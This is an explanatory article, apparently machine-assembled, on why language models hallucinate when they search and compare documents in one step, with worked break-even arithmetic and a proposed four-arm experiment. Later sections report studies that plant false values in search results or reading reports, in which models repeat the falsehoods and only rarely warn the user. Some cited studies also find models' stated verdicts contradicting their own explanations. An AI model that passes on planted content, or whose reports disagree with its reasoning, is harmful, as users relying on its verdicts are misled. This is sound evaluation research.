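# Hallucination when a language model searches and compares in one step

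## Searching and comparing with a language model, and how it hallucinates

A language model is a program that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each based on the text before it. That earlier text is called the context, and it includes the user's instructions, any documents pasted in, and the model's own output so far. People now use language models to compare documents. A patent examiner may want to know whether an invention is new, a lawyer whether two contracts conflict, and a fact-checker whether a study supports the claim that cites it. Each of these jobs requires finding the relevant texts and then judging how they relate to the invention, contract or claim being checked. The result of that judgement is the verdict, such as "same", "different", "supported", "contradicted" or "cannot tell".

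Many systems have the model both find the evidence and judge it in a merged step, meaning one model call or one continuous context. In a split pipeline, one stage finds the evidence and a separate stage judges it, using only what the first stage passes along. The worry about merged steps is hallucination, where a model presents as fact something that the available evidence does not support, or even contradicts. There are few direct tests of this, and several of them measure something slightly different.

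### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The standard way to give a model evidence is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system fetches passages from a collection and places them in the model's context, and the model uses them to answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They wanted a model whose knowledge people could inspect and update without retraining it. Their collection was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another did the same with the question, so that a question and a passage that answered it got vectors that matched well. The system then took the five or ten best matches.

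What it did next differs from today's usual practice. In the simpler of the two versions, the system joined each passage to the question separately, worked out how probable each answer was given that passage alone, and added up the results, weighted by relevance:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the fetched passages. Suppose the search returns two passages with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the answer "refuted" has a probability of 0.9 given the first passage and 0.2 given the second, its combined probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

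Current pipelines have more stages, which *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes in their usual order. The system rewrites a vague query to improve the search. It retrieves passages by matching keywords, comparing vectors, or both, and then reranks them so that the most relevant come first. It may also trim the passages to the sentences that bear on the query. In the most common design, it then pastes the remaining text into the context with the query, and the model writes its answer with all the passages present at once. Any passage, relevant or not, can therefore affect the answer.

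Comparison was part of RAG from the start. One of the 2020 tests was FEVER, in which a system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or holds too little information. Lewis and colleagues' system got 72.5% of these verdicts right, compared with 64.0% for the same kind of model without retrieval and 76.8% for the best purpose-built pipeline at the time. For 90% of claims, its ten best matches included an article that human annotators had marked as evidence, so it evidently got some verdicts wrong even when it had retrieved the right article.

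Lewis and colleagues also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove, merge or replace one part of a system and measure what changes. When they froze the retriever, so that it could not learn from the task, the share of exactly right answers on a set of everyday search questions fell from 44.0% to 41.2%. Replacing it with an ordinary keyword search lowered the share to 31.8%. A change that hurts performance on one task can help on another, however. On FEVER, the keyword search did slightly better than the learned retriever (75.1% against 74.5%), perhaps because FEVER claims are full of names.

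### An everyday comparison

For example, a company might want to check a draft policy against a library of regulations before adopting it. The policy tells staff to delete customer records after two years, but one regulation requires firms to keep transaction records for five years. A language model checking the policy has to find that rule among thousands of clauses and then decide whether the policy breaks it.

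Deciding whether two clauses conflict is harder than it looks. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding contradictions across workplace policies, counts two clauses as contradictory when there is a situation to which both apply and nothing a person could do in that situation would comply with both. A leave policy for university faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff do not conflict, because they never apply to the same employee. In the records example, the five-year rule might bind only banks, or the next clause might exempt accounts that never made a transaction. A model given the rule without that next clause may well report a conflict that does not exist.

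Companies do run checks like this. *ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that extracts obligations from financial regulations, matches them to a bank's internal policies and labels each match "compliant", "partial gap" or "full gap". On 423 test pairs it reached an F1 of 87.7. F1 is a score out of 100 that drops both when a system misses real problems and when it raises false ones. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the best language-model set-up scored 94% on checking privacy policies for regulatory compliance, while AutoCompliance, an older tool built on a trained classifier, scored 48%. So models often do this work well, and their hallucinations are failures at a task they can mostly perform.

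### Three things people call a single step

Papers and product descriptions use "single step" for three different arrangements.

One method is a single call over supplied text, in which the company pastes the whole library into the prompt, adds the draft policy, and asks for the conflicts. No search engine is involved, and the model picks the relevant clauses within the call, where nobody can inspect the selection. Sami and colleagues call this whole-document prompting. They object that when the task is to find every conflict within a collection, a model that simply receives the full text has no mechanism for working through the possible pairs of clauses one by one. One of their test collections has 1,755 clauses, which make more than 1.5 million pairs.

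Another is an agent working in one context. An agent is a model that chooses its own actions, such as running a search, until it decides to stop. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, models the agent's context as a working memory that grows with every action. A search adds the passages it found, and a reasoning step adds any interim conclusion the model wrote. The model uses everything in the context to choose its next action and, finally, its answer. In the records example, the agent might search for "data retention", find a privacy rule that favours early deletion, note that the policy looks fine, and then search again with that note still in its context.

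The last is plain RAG, in which a separate retriever fetches a fixed set of passages and the model answers once. The search is already separate from the judgement here, but the model still has to pick out the useful passages and give the verdict in the same call. If the five-year rule is not among the passages, the model cannot go back for it.

Results for one arrangement may not hold for the others, because each can fail differently. A single call over the full library can't be harmed by a bad search, but it may be harmed by the length of the input. With plain RAG, the text is short, but the search may have missed the rule. Only the agent can carry a premature conclusion from one round of searching into the next. If whole-document prompting does worse than a split pipeline in an experiment, the long input may be the reason, and the result is not evidence about agents.

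### Forms of hallucination in a comparison

Older research on text generation divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which can't be verified from the source. For language models, *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) instead separates factuality hallucination, which contradicts real-world facts, from faithfulness hallucination, which contradicts the user's input or the model's own output. Two of its examples of faithfulness hallucination apply directly to searching and comparing. In one, a retrieved passage places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region, but the model's summary places it in mountain ranges. In the other, a model correctly derives 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3.

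The Nile error corresponds to a verdict that contradicts the passage, such as answering that deleting records after two years complies when the five-year rule is in the context. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested for a similar error in *Beyond Verdicts*. They gave three models 84 false claims that cite real scientific studies, along with the cited study or selected passages from it, and asked whether each claim was correct. No model in any setting returned the expected "incorrect" more than 77% of the time. Only some of the other answers were hallucinations. "Correct" endorses a claim that the study does not support, whereas "not enough information" is an abstention, in which the model declines to give a verdict. Ghafoor and colleagues count the two separately, and combining them would overstate how often the models hallucinate.

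A model can also give a verdict that contradicts its own explanation, which is similar to the equation error. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models whether more than 1,400 programs met their written requirements, which is also a comparison of one text with another. Two of the prompts asked for an explanation as well as a verdict. GPT-4o produced 61 contradictions, roughly 2% of the verdicts, and in 93% of these it rejected the program but approved it in the explanation. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 147, roughly 5%, and mostly did the opposite, answering "yes" and then listing faults. Both models are now old, but *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) records a similar case with GPT-5-mini, which rejected a claim in its explanation but returned the verdict that the claim was correct. The claim was correct, so a scorer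 who looked only at verdicts would have marked the output as a success.

Agreement between a verdict and its explanation doesn't prove quality either. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had twelve models judge pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages and compared the results with human preferences. The models could produce explanations that fitted their verdicts even when the verdicts disagreed with the human judges.

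Sometimes the contradiction is between runs. The company submits the same policy and the same regulations twice and gets "compliant" on Monday and "full gap" on Tuesday. At least one of these verdicts is wrong, but neither output shows a problem when read alone. Ghafoor and colleagues ran every input three times and measured the share of claims that got the same verdict each time. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% on this measure when it had detailed instructions, but it returned the expected "incorrect" for at most 44.58% of the claims. Repeating a question can therefore reveal an unstable verdict, but getting the same verdict each time doesn't show that it is correct.

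The last form is the invented quotation. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an example from a real court filing. The filing cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with a correct reference, but attributes to it a sentence calling a lawyer's duty to supervise "nondelegable". That sentence does not appear in the opinion, and checking only that the case exists would not reveal the error.

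A simple program can check whether a quotation appears in its source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 medical questions, along with sections of clinical guidelines, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Allowing for small formatting differences and marked omissions, all of Claude Opus 5's quotations appeared in the cited section, compared with 69.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A quotation that fails to match may be a loose paraphrase or an invention. But even a real quotation may not fully support the claim it is attached to. According to a model that Zhang and colleagues used as a judge, the attached quotations fully supported only 37.1% of Opus 5's claims. When they searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the figure rose to 85.1%. So most of the shortfall came from Opus 5's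 choice of quotations rather than from claims the guidelines didn't support.

People often describe hallucinations as "confident", which can mean either that the wording is unhedged, as in "the policy clearly complies", or that the stated probability is high, as in "compliant, confidence 0.97". A model can write a cautious paragraph and still put 0.97 at the end of it. A study that counts hedging words therefore measures a different kind of confidence from one that compares stated probabilities with how often the model is right.

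### Faithfulness and truth

An answer is faithful if it follows from the passages the model received, and true if it matches the facts. It can be one without being the other.

Suppose the library holds an outdated regulation with a two-year retention period, and the legislature has since raised it to five. The model fetches the old text and answers that the policy complies. The answer is faithful to the text it fetched, but false. Lewis and colleagues created this situation deliberately. They listed 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one. The same model got about 70% right with the Wikipedia of the matching year, but 4% with the 2016 Wikipedia and the office-holders of 2018.

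Suppose the search returns only rules on tax records, but the model correctly answers that the policy breaks a five-year rule on transaction records, because that rule was in its training data. This answer is true but unfaithful, since the search results don't support it. Similarly, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no fetched passage contained the answer.

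Whether the lucky answer is a hallucination depends on the definition. Li and colleagues use the word for plausible content that is factually incorrect, logically inconsistent or at odds with what the user wanted, and a true answer usually wouldn't meet that definition. Under a stricter definition, a hallucination is any statement that the available evidence does not support, so the lucky answer counts. The stricter definition suits comparisons better because a compliance officer needs to see which rule the policy breaks, and an answer that isn't based on any passage gives the officer nothing to check. Under this definition, the faithful answer from the outdated library is an error but not a hallucination, and the way to fix it is to update the library.

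The distinction matters because most reading experiments score verdicts and only some score support. Guo and colleagues' compliance system includes MiniCheck, a program that filters out justifications the retrieved passages don't support. When they removed it, the F1 score for verdicts barely changed, going from 87.7 to 87.2, but the share of output properly grounded in the passages fell from 94.2% to 86.7%. Scoring verdicts alone would have missed that drop. They appear to have computed the grounding score with MiniCheck itself, which may inflate it, although the scores did correlate with human ratings (0.83).

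## Why a shared context could mislead a comparison, and how to test it

When a model searches and compares in one step, its context still contains everything from the search when it writes the verdict, including irrelevant passages and its own remarks about them. Separating the two steps could help because this material can lead the model to the wrong verdict, but the model sometimes needs the same material to make the comparison.

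### What the verdict depends on

Lewis and colleagues' formula for RAG makes the difference visible. Li, Verga and colleagues (2024), in *ALR²*, write it like this:

p(y | q) = Σ_z p(z | q) × p(y | z, q)

Here q is the question, including the policy or claim to check, z is a passage, and y is a possible verdict. As before, p(z | q) is the weight of the passage, and p(y | z, q) is the probability of the verdict given the passage and the question.

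Because p(y | z, q) is conditioned on a single passage, a privacy rule that favours early deletion can't change how the model interprets the five-year rule on transaction records. It can only add a separate weighted term to the total.

In the design most common today, all the passages instead share one context, c. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, write the probability of an answer as a product over its tokens, the words or pieces of words that make it up. In the notation used here:

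p(answer | q, c) = Π_k p(a_k | a_1, …, a_(k−1), c, q)

Here, a_k is the k-th token, and Π_k multiplies the terms. A verdict at the end of the answer therefore depends on every passage in c and on everything the model has already written, including a premature note that the policy looks fine.

In a split pipeline with a fresh context, the formula becomes:

p(y | q, c) = Σ_z p(z | q, c) × p(y | z, q)

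Now z is the evidence note, the extract or summary that the searching stage (the selector) writes for the judging stage (the judge). The selector has all of c, but the judge has only the question and the note. Distractors, which are passages that resemble what was asked for but don't answer the question, can't reach the judge unless the selector copies them into the note. The judge also misses anything useful that the selector left out, such as an exemption in the next clause.

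Telling a model to list its evidence before answering does not restrict the answer to that evidence if the passages stay in the context. Li, Verga and colleagues' retrieve-then-reason method has two stages, but it keeps the full text in the context for the second. Its last term is therefore p(y | z, q, c), where the answer y can depend on the whole context c as well as the question q and the retrieved evidence z.

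A judge with a fresh context also can't catch an invented note. When Li, Verga and colleagues simply prompted the model Command-R to retrieve supporting facts, about 61% of the sentences it returned did not appear in the text.

### The model's own earlier text

Several experiments have deliberately placed errors in a model's context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns in long tasks. The more mistakes it inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and using larger models didn't fix the problem. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered multiple-choice questions after wrong answers had appeared in the conversation. More than 75% of their wrong choices repeated one of those answers. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, even an incorrect one.

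Recognising the error doesn't always help. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle and kept only the runs in which the model labelled the draft as wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without a draft. The Nemotron models partly recovered, and in some cases did better than without one.

None of these tasks involved comparing documents, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how often it spoils a comparison. Hu and colleagues studied a closer case. They traced how much each earlier piece of text contributed to each part of a RAG answer, and observed that hallucinated parts drew more on the model's own previous output and less on the supplied passages. This is only a correlation, though, and a model may rely on its own text because the passages were unhelpful.

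*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to remove this influence. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, and answers those questions. In the "factored" version, it answers them without the draft in its context, which improved results further on all three tasks.

But earlier errors can be useful information. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) describes a test in which an agent repeated a failed call most often when the failed step was deleted and it retried from a clean context. Deleting the step did not raise its success rate either. A judge with a fresh context could likewise repeat a mistake that the searching stage had already found and corrected.

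### Why a perfect reader wouldn't need a split

There is a simple argument that splitting can never help an ideal model. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data processing inequality, a result from information theory:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

A message written from the full context cannot contain more information about the correct answer than the context itself. A judge with the full context could always write the same message, ignore everything else, and reach the same verdict, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than that of a judge who sees only the message.

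However, real models don't use their context perfectly. Tran and Kiela point out that the guarantee disappears when a model uses its context badly, because a good note may then preserve more than the model would have extracted itself. The theoretical case for splitting depends entirely on models using their context imperfectly.

The researchers tested the idea with Qwen3-30B-A3B on questions that require four linked facts. They compared a single call with a sequence of calls that passed messages along, giving each arrangement the same cap of 1,000 reasoning tokens. When they replaced 30% of the context with random tokens, the single call was more accurate, but at 70% the sequence was clearly better. Masking tokens gave a similar pattern. When they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the condition most like a bad search, the single call stayed ahead throughout, although by less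 than with a clean context.

This counts against a simple version of the case for splitting, but it doesn't test that case directly. The sequence divided the reasoning into steps but had no stage dedicated to filtering out irrelevant passages, and Tran and Kiela measured accuracy, not hallucination.

The note's content matters as much as who reads it. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If several workers each search part of the list and return only the second-smallest number they find, the model combining their results may not have the answer. It will have the answer if each worker returns its two smallest numbers.

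Xu and colleagues separate the loss from this kind of system into three parts: information destroyed by dividing the input, mistakes by the workers, and mistakes in combining their results. They prove that dividing a long enough input gives a lower loss than using a single model, if the single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to the input's length and the loss per chunk stays bounded. But if the answer depends on connections that the workers' notes can't carry, better models won't remove the resulting loss. This could easily happen when a rule and its exemption are in different chunks.

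### A break-even example

This example uses **invented numbers** to illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a search returns ten passages, of which one is the regulation needed to judge the company's policy and nine are distractors. Given only the policy and the right regulation, the model gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. Each distractor independently has a 3% chance of making an otherwise correct verdict wrong.

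The merged step gives the right verdict only if the model handles the clean pair correctly and all nine distractors fail to mislead it:

0.95 × 0.97⁹ ≈ 0.72

It therefore errs about 28% of the time.

In the split pipeline, a selector passes one passage to a judge with a fresh context. Suppose the selector picks the right passage 90% of the time, and the judge is right 95% of the time when given the right passage and always wrong otherwise. The pipeline is then right 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of the time, so its error rate is 14.5%, about half that of the merged step.

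To find the break-even point, call the selector's recall r. This is the share of cases in which it keeps the right passage. The split wins when:

r × 0.95 > 0.95 × 0.97⁹

The 0.95 cancels, leaving r > 0.97⁹, or about 76%. A selector with 70% recall would make the system worse, however well the judge handled a clean pair. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. Their method has a model recite the relevant evidence and then answer from a new, shorter prompt. They left open-source models out of one set of results because failed retrieval pushed them below the baseline.

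Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, and they don't all err in the same direction.

**Distractors aren't equally harmful.** *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measured the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B with the right passage alone (81.1%), with a weak distractor added (80.1%), and with a hard one added (75.2%). The relative losses are about 1% and 7%. If each of the nine distractors in the example reduced accuracy by 1%, the break-even recall would rise to 91%, and the selector with 90% recall would fall just below it. If each reduced accuracy by 7%, the break-even recall would fall to 52%. The harm also depends on the task. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), one distractor cut performance by more than 26% on questions needing two linked facts, but by about 14% on those needing three or four.

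Distractors aren't independent. Nine passages might all repeat the same outdated rule. In the extreme case where they all mislead the model on the same 3% of questions, the merged step errs only about 8% of the time, and the split needs 97% recall to do better.

**The selector faces the same distractors as the judge.** Amiraz and colleagues found that different models tend to be misled by the same passages, and that irrelevant passages ranked near the top are the most misleading. Reranking made the top-ranked irrelevant passages even more misleading, probably because a passage that gets through two stages of search is also likely to mislead the model that answers. The selector's recall may therefore be lowest on the questions where splitting selection from judging would help most.

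A verdict may depend on more than one passage. If it depends on three, and the selector keeps each independently with 90% probability, the selector keeps all three only 73% of the time, which is below the original break-even point.

**A missing passage needn't produce a wrong verdict**, because the judge could answer "cannot tell". If it always did so when the selector failed, the split would give wrong verdicts in 4.5% of cases and abstain in 10%. Its accuracy would still be 85.5%, but it would hallucinate far less than the original calculation suggests.

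### What else changes with a split

Comparing the scores of a merged system and a split one on the same questions doesn't isolate the effect of the shared context. The split system usually also has more model calls, more tokens, more detailed instructions and a more structured output, any of which could explain an improvement. Jarmak (2026) makes the general point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an ablation that changes several things at once measures only their combined effect.

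Extra computation is a serious confound. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies of systems in which several model calls exchange messages. Of 123 comparisons where such a system beat a single answer from one model, 53 showed no gain once the baseline could also draw several answers. In the data from Choi and colleagues (2025), for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate between five copies of a model was right 71.5% of the time, but a vote among five answers without debate reached 74.7%.

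Researchers can make the budgets equal in several ways. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. A system can match another on some of these while using much more of the rest, so the choice of which to match may affect the result. Tran and Kiela set equal caps on reasoning tokens and found that single calls usually matched or beat the alternatives. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) matched compute budgets instead and found the multi-agent systems more efficient.

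Input length is another confound, since a fresh context is normally shorter. Du and colleagues masked all the irrelevant text in the inputs to two small models, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task. Splitting search and comparison could therefore help with a very long input even if no distractor misled the model. This effect should matter much less for ten short passages.

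Moving a review to a fresh context can also change what information the model has. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared a model's reviews of its own work in the same session and in a fresh one, using 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors. The F1 score was 28.6% in the fresh session and 27.1% in the same session, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the fresh reviewer didn't receive the original request, so even a large difference would have been hard to interpret. The records also have problems. Song excluded one same-session run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files.

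### A four-arm test

Adding two intermediate arms would separate most of these explanations. All four arms use the same model, questions and retrieved passages.

| Arm | What is in the context at the verdict | Token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Question, all passages, the model's output so far | Ordinary |
| Merged, equal budget | The same | Matched to the staged arms |
| Staged, shared context | Question, all passages, selection reasoning, evidence note | Staged |
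| Staged, fresh contexts | Question and evidence note only | Staged |

Comparing the two merged arms shows the effect of the extra tokens, which the model could use to reason for longer or to generate several answers and take a vote. Models may not use all the tokens a higher limit allows, so the experimenter has to record how many they actually use. Tran and Kiela found that the visible reasoning of Gemini 2.5 models levelled off well below the token budget they had requested.

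The equal-budget merged arm and the shared-context staged arm both contain the distractors, so comparing them shows the effect of structure. The staged arm has separate instructions and requires the model to write down the evidence before judging it.

Comparing the two staged arms tests the theory. Both should use the same evidence note, generated once, and the same judging instructions. The only difference should be that the judge in the shared-context arm also gets the other passages and the selector's reasoning. If the fresh-context arm does better, something in that extra material was doing harm. If the shared-context arm does better, the judge was using information that the note left out.

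A company deciding which system to buy may care most about how the fully merged arm compares with the fully split one. That comparison measures the total benefit of splitting but doesn't show where the benefit came from. For instance, if the equal-budget merged arm did just as well as the split arm, the company could keep one context and pay for more reasoning.

The contrast between the staged arms is still somewhat ambiguous, because a fresh context removes the distractors, the model's earlier reasoning and a lot of text all at once. Two more arms would help separate these effects. One would give the judge all the passages but not the selector's reasoning, and the other would pad the fresh context with blank space to the length of the shared one.

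The experimenter should also record whether each note kept the necessary passage. This gives the selector's recall and shows whether the fresh context does worse mainly on questions where the selector left that passage out. For each arm, the experimenter should separately count right verdicts, wrong verdicts, abstentions and justifications that the passages don't support.

Every arm answers the same questions, so the analysis can compare them question by question. For right-or-wrong verdicts, Jarmak recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one arm gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the two staged arms disagree in this way on 34 of 200 questions, and the fresh context is right on 24 of the 34. If either arm were equally likely to be right on each of those questions, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.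 With only 17 disagreements, split 12 to 5, the proportion is the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so a small experiment could easily miss a real effect.

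## Experiments that change the retrieved passages

The four-arm test keeps the passages fixed and changes how the model works through them. Most published experiments instead hold the question and the model fixed and change the passages, by removing a key fact, adding a contradiction or planting a false value. None of the experiments in this section compares a merged step with a split pipeline, but they do show how often bad passages turn a right verdict into a wrong one. The case for splitting rests on the assumption that this happens often.

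### Passages that don't contain the answer

If a search for the five-year rule on transaction records returns only clauses about tax records, the right verdict is "cannot tell". *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a definition for such cases. A context is sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The plausible answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated regulation can be sufficient, and nobody needs to know the right answer to apply the test. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

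Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label contexts as sufficient or insufficient, and its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases. In a sample from MuSiQue, whose questions each need two to four linked facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. The larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it was not.

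Even when the context was insufficient, the best models were right 35–62% of the time. Many right answers remained after Joren and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer with no context. Under the stricter definition, right answers given with insufficient context are still hallucinations.

Joren and colleagues sorted existing questions by whether their contexts were sufficient, so the questions with insufficient contexts may simply have been harder. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, avoided this problem by giving each question two contexts that differ only in whether they include the key information. A model over-answers if it answers when the information is missing, and over-abstains if it declines when the information is there. Gemma-4-31B over-answered on 23.0% of the questions and over-abstained on 7.5%. Most of the 39 models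 also over-answered more often than they over-abstained, but Olmo-3-7B over-answered on 12.2% and over-abstained on 48.4%.

Twelve of these models can run with or without written reasoning before the answer, and turning it on increased over-answering in ten of them. For Qwen3.6-27B, over-answering rose from 27.9% to 56.6%, while over-abstention fell from 6.4% to 2.1%. Qwen3.5-9B was the clearest exception, with over-answering down from 32.1% to 17.3%. The increases are consistent with the idea that a model's own text can lead it towards an unsupported verdict. But reasoning also gives a model more chances to recall the answer from training, which Zhang, Peng and colleagues count as over-answering even when the answer is right.

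### Passages that contradict each other

A company's library may hold both the old and the current version of a rule, along with emails that misquote it. Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark called DRQA to test how models handle such conflicts. It has 568 questions about invented companies, such as how far a grocery chain has cut its food waste. Each question comes with five or ten documents, only one of which gives the current figure. Some of the others give an outdated figure, some give a plausible false one, and some discuss the topic without answering. Because the facts are invented, a model can't recall them from training, and all three models tested scored 0% without the documents.

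The correct document was always in the context, yet accuracy was very low:

| Model | Five documents | Ten documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.8% | 10.6% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 15.0% | 10.9% |

These are small models, and the task may be unfairly hard. The models didn't receive the documents' dates separately and saw only those mentioned in the text. Only phrases such as "last I heard" distinguished the false documents, so a careful human might not always have been able to pick the current figure either. Going from five documents to ten also lengthens the input, so the extra contradictions may not explain the whole drop. Li, Khondaker and colleagues used a language model to judge accuracy and had not checked its verdicts against human ones.

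The proposed remedy adds a small separate step before answering, in which the model receives each document on its own and assesses whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The system combines this assessment with a measure of how sharply each document narrows down the next token. As the model writes its answer, the system raises the probability of tokens favoured by the most promising document and lowers the probability of those favoured by the least promising one. All the documents stay in the main context.

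With five documents, this raised accuracy from 17.8% to 21.5% for the 9B model and from 11.4% to 16.7% for the 2B model. The separate check on each document produced most of the gain. Without it, the 2B model fell to about 10.4%, below its ordinary score. Dropping the token measure made almost no difference. Judging documents one at a time couldn't have helped much more, because an outdated document also contains enough information to answer the question and should pass the same check.

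### False values planted in search results

In DRQA, the context contains the correct figure. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the correct answer with a false one. They gave fourteen models 418 factual questions and a web search tool, and had another model rewrite the search results so that the false answer fitted the surrounding text. For a question about the German chancellor, the false answer could be a plausible one (the former chancellor Olaf Scholz), an invented name (Teslan Fengrave) or something irrelevant (the number 11).

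On average, the models repeated the plausible answer 68.0% of the time, the invented one 36.9% of the time, and the irrelevant one 12.6% of the time. Some of this is unavoidable, since people give models a search tool because the models can't answer everything without one. But even on questions that a model had answered correctly without searching, it switched to the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time. For example, all fourteen models correctly answered without searching that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II when given the altered results.

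Stronger models did better but still made these errors often. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the plausible false answer roughly half the time. They abandoned a correct answer in 33–40% of cases.

The models sometimes mentioned a problem in their reasoning and still gave the false answer. When the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B repeated a planted value from a search, its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 59.3% of runs and the correct value in 28.5%. Across the search tests and a parallel set of calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false value included a warning about it.

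Instructions helped slightly. Across six models, telling them to compare search results with their own knowledge lowered the repetition rate from 75.4% to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy with genuine results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to use the tool again to check conflicts lowered the repetition rate less, to 70.0%, but did not reduce accuracy.

One of Yang and colleagues' tests resembles a split pipeline, where a judge with a fresh context works from an evidence note. In the test, a model answered questions about long documents using another model's reading report, to which the researchers had added a false claim. The claim appeared in 94.7% of the answers, and in 91.9% of the answers to questions the model could get right without the report.

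### Context compliance

When a passage contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may follow the passage. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this context compliance. The final answer alone doesn't show how the model used the passage. Suppose a retrieved passage repeats the common belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that answers "no" may have recognised the false premise, or it may have ignored the passage.

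To make the process visible, they designed Context-Driven Decomposition (CDD), which takes the model through five steps:

1. It states the answer that the retrieved context implies.
2. It states the answer it would give from its own knowledge.
3. It compares the two answers.
4. If they conflict, it picks out the premise responsible and assesses whether that premise violates established history or science.
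5. It resolves the conflict and gives a final answer.

The retrieved text is already in the model's context at step 2, so the model's "own" answer isn't independent of it. CDD therefore adds structure to a merged step instead of splitting it.

Chen and colleagues took 2,250 questions and claims from three standard datasets and paired each with its original context and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash made four types of alterations and was also the main model tested. The table shows its accuracy with the altered contexts.

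| Method | Entity swap | Logical contradiction | Temporal shift | Distractor evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Standard RAG | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 62.0% | 61.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| Conflict-aware prompt | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| CDD | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

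The conflict-aware prompt tells the model to use the context but override it where it conflicts with established facts. On average, this prompt alone beats standard RAG by 10.5 points, compared with 15.1 for CDD. The rest of CDD's advantage comes mainly from swapped entities and logical contradictions, which give it a specific false statement to isolate. With distractors, the difference between CDD and standard RAG is well within the margin of error. This is disappointing, because an ordinary bad search is more likely to return distractors than carefully falsified text.

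In the ablation, average accuracy fell to 65.1% without step 4 and to 66.0% without step 3. To check whether CDD worked just by making the model write more, Chen and colleagues also tried a sham prompt of matched length, with five steps that had no useful content, such as restating the question and listing the entities in it. Accuracy was 40.1%, lower than with standard RAG or with no context. Extra steps alone therefore don't help, but they may be less harmful than this result suggests, since some of the drop could come from badly formatted answers.

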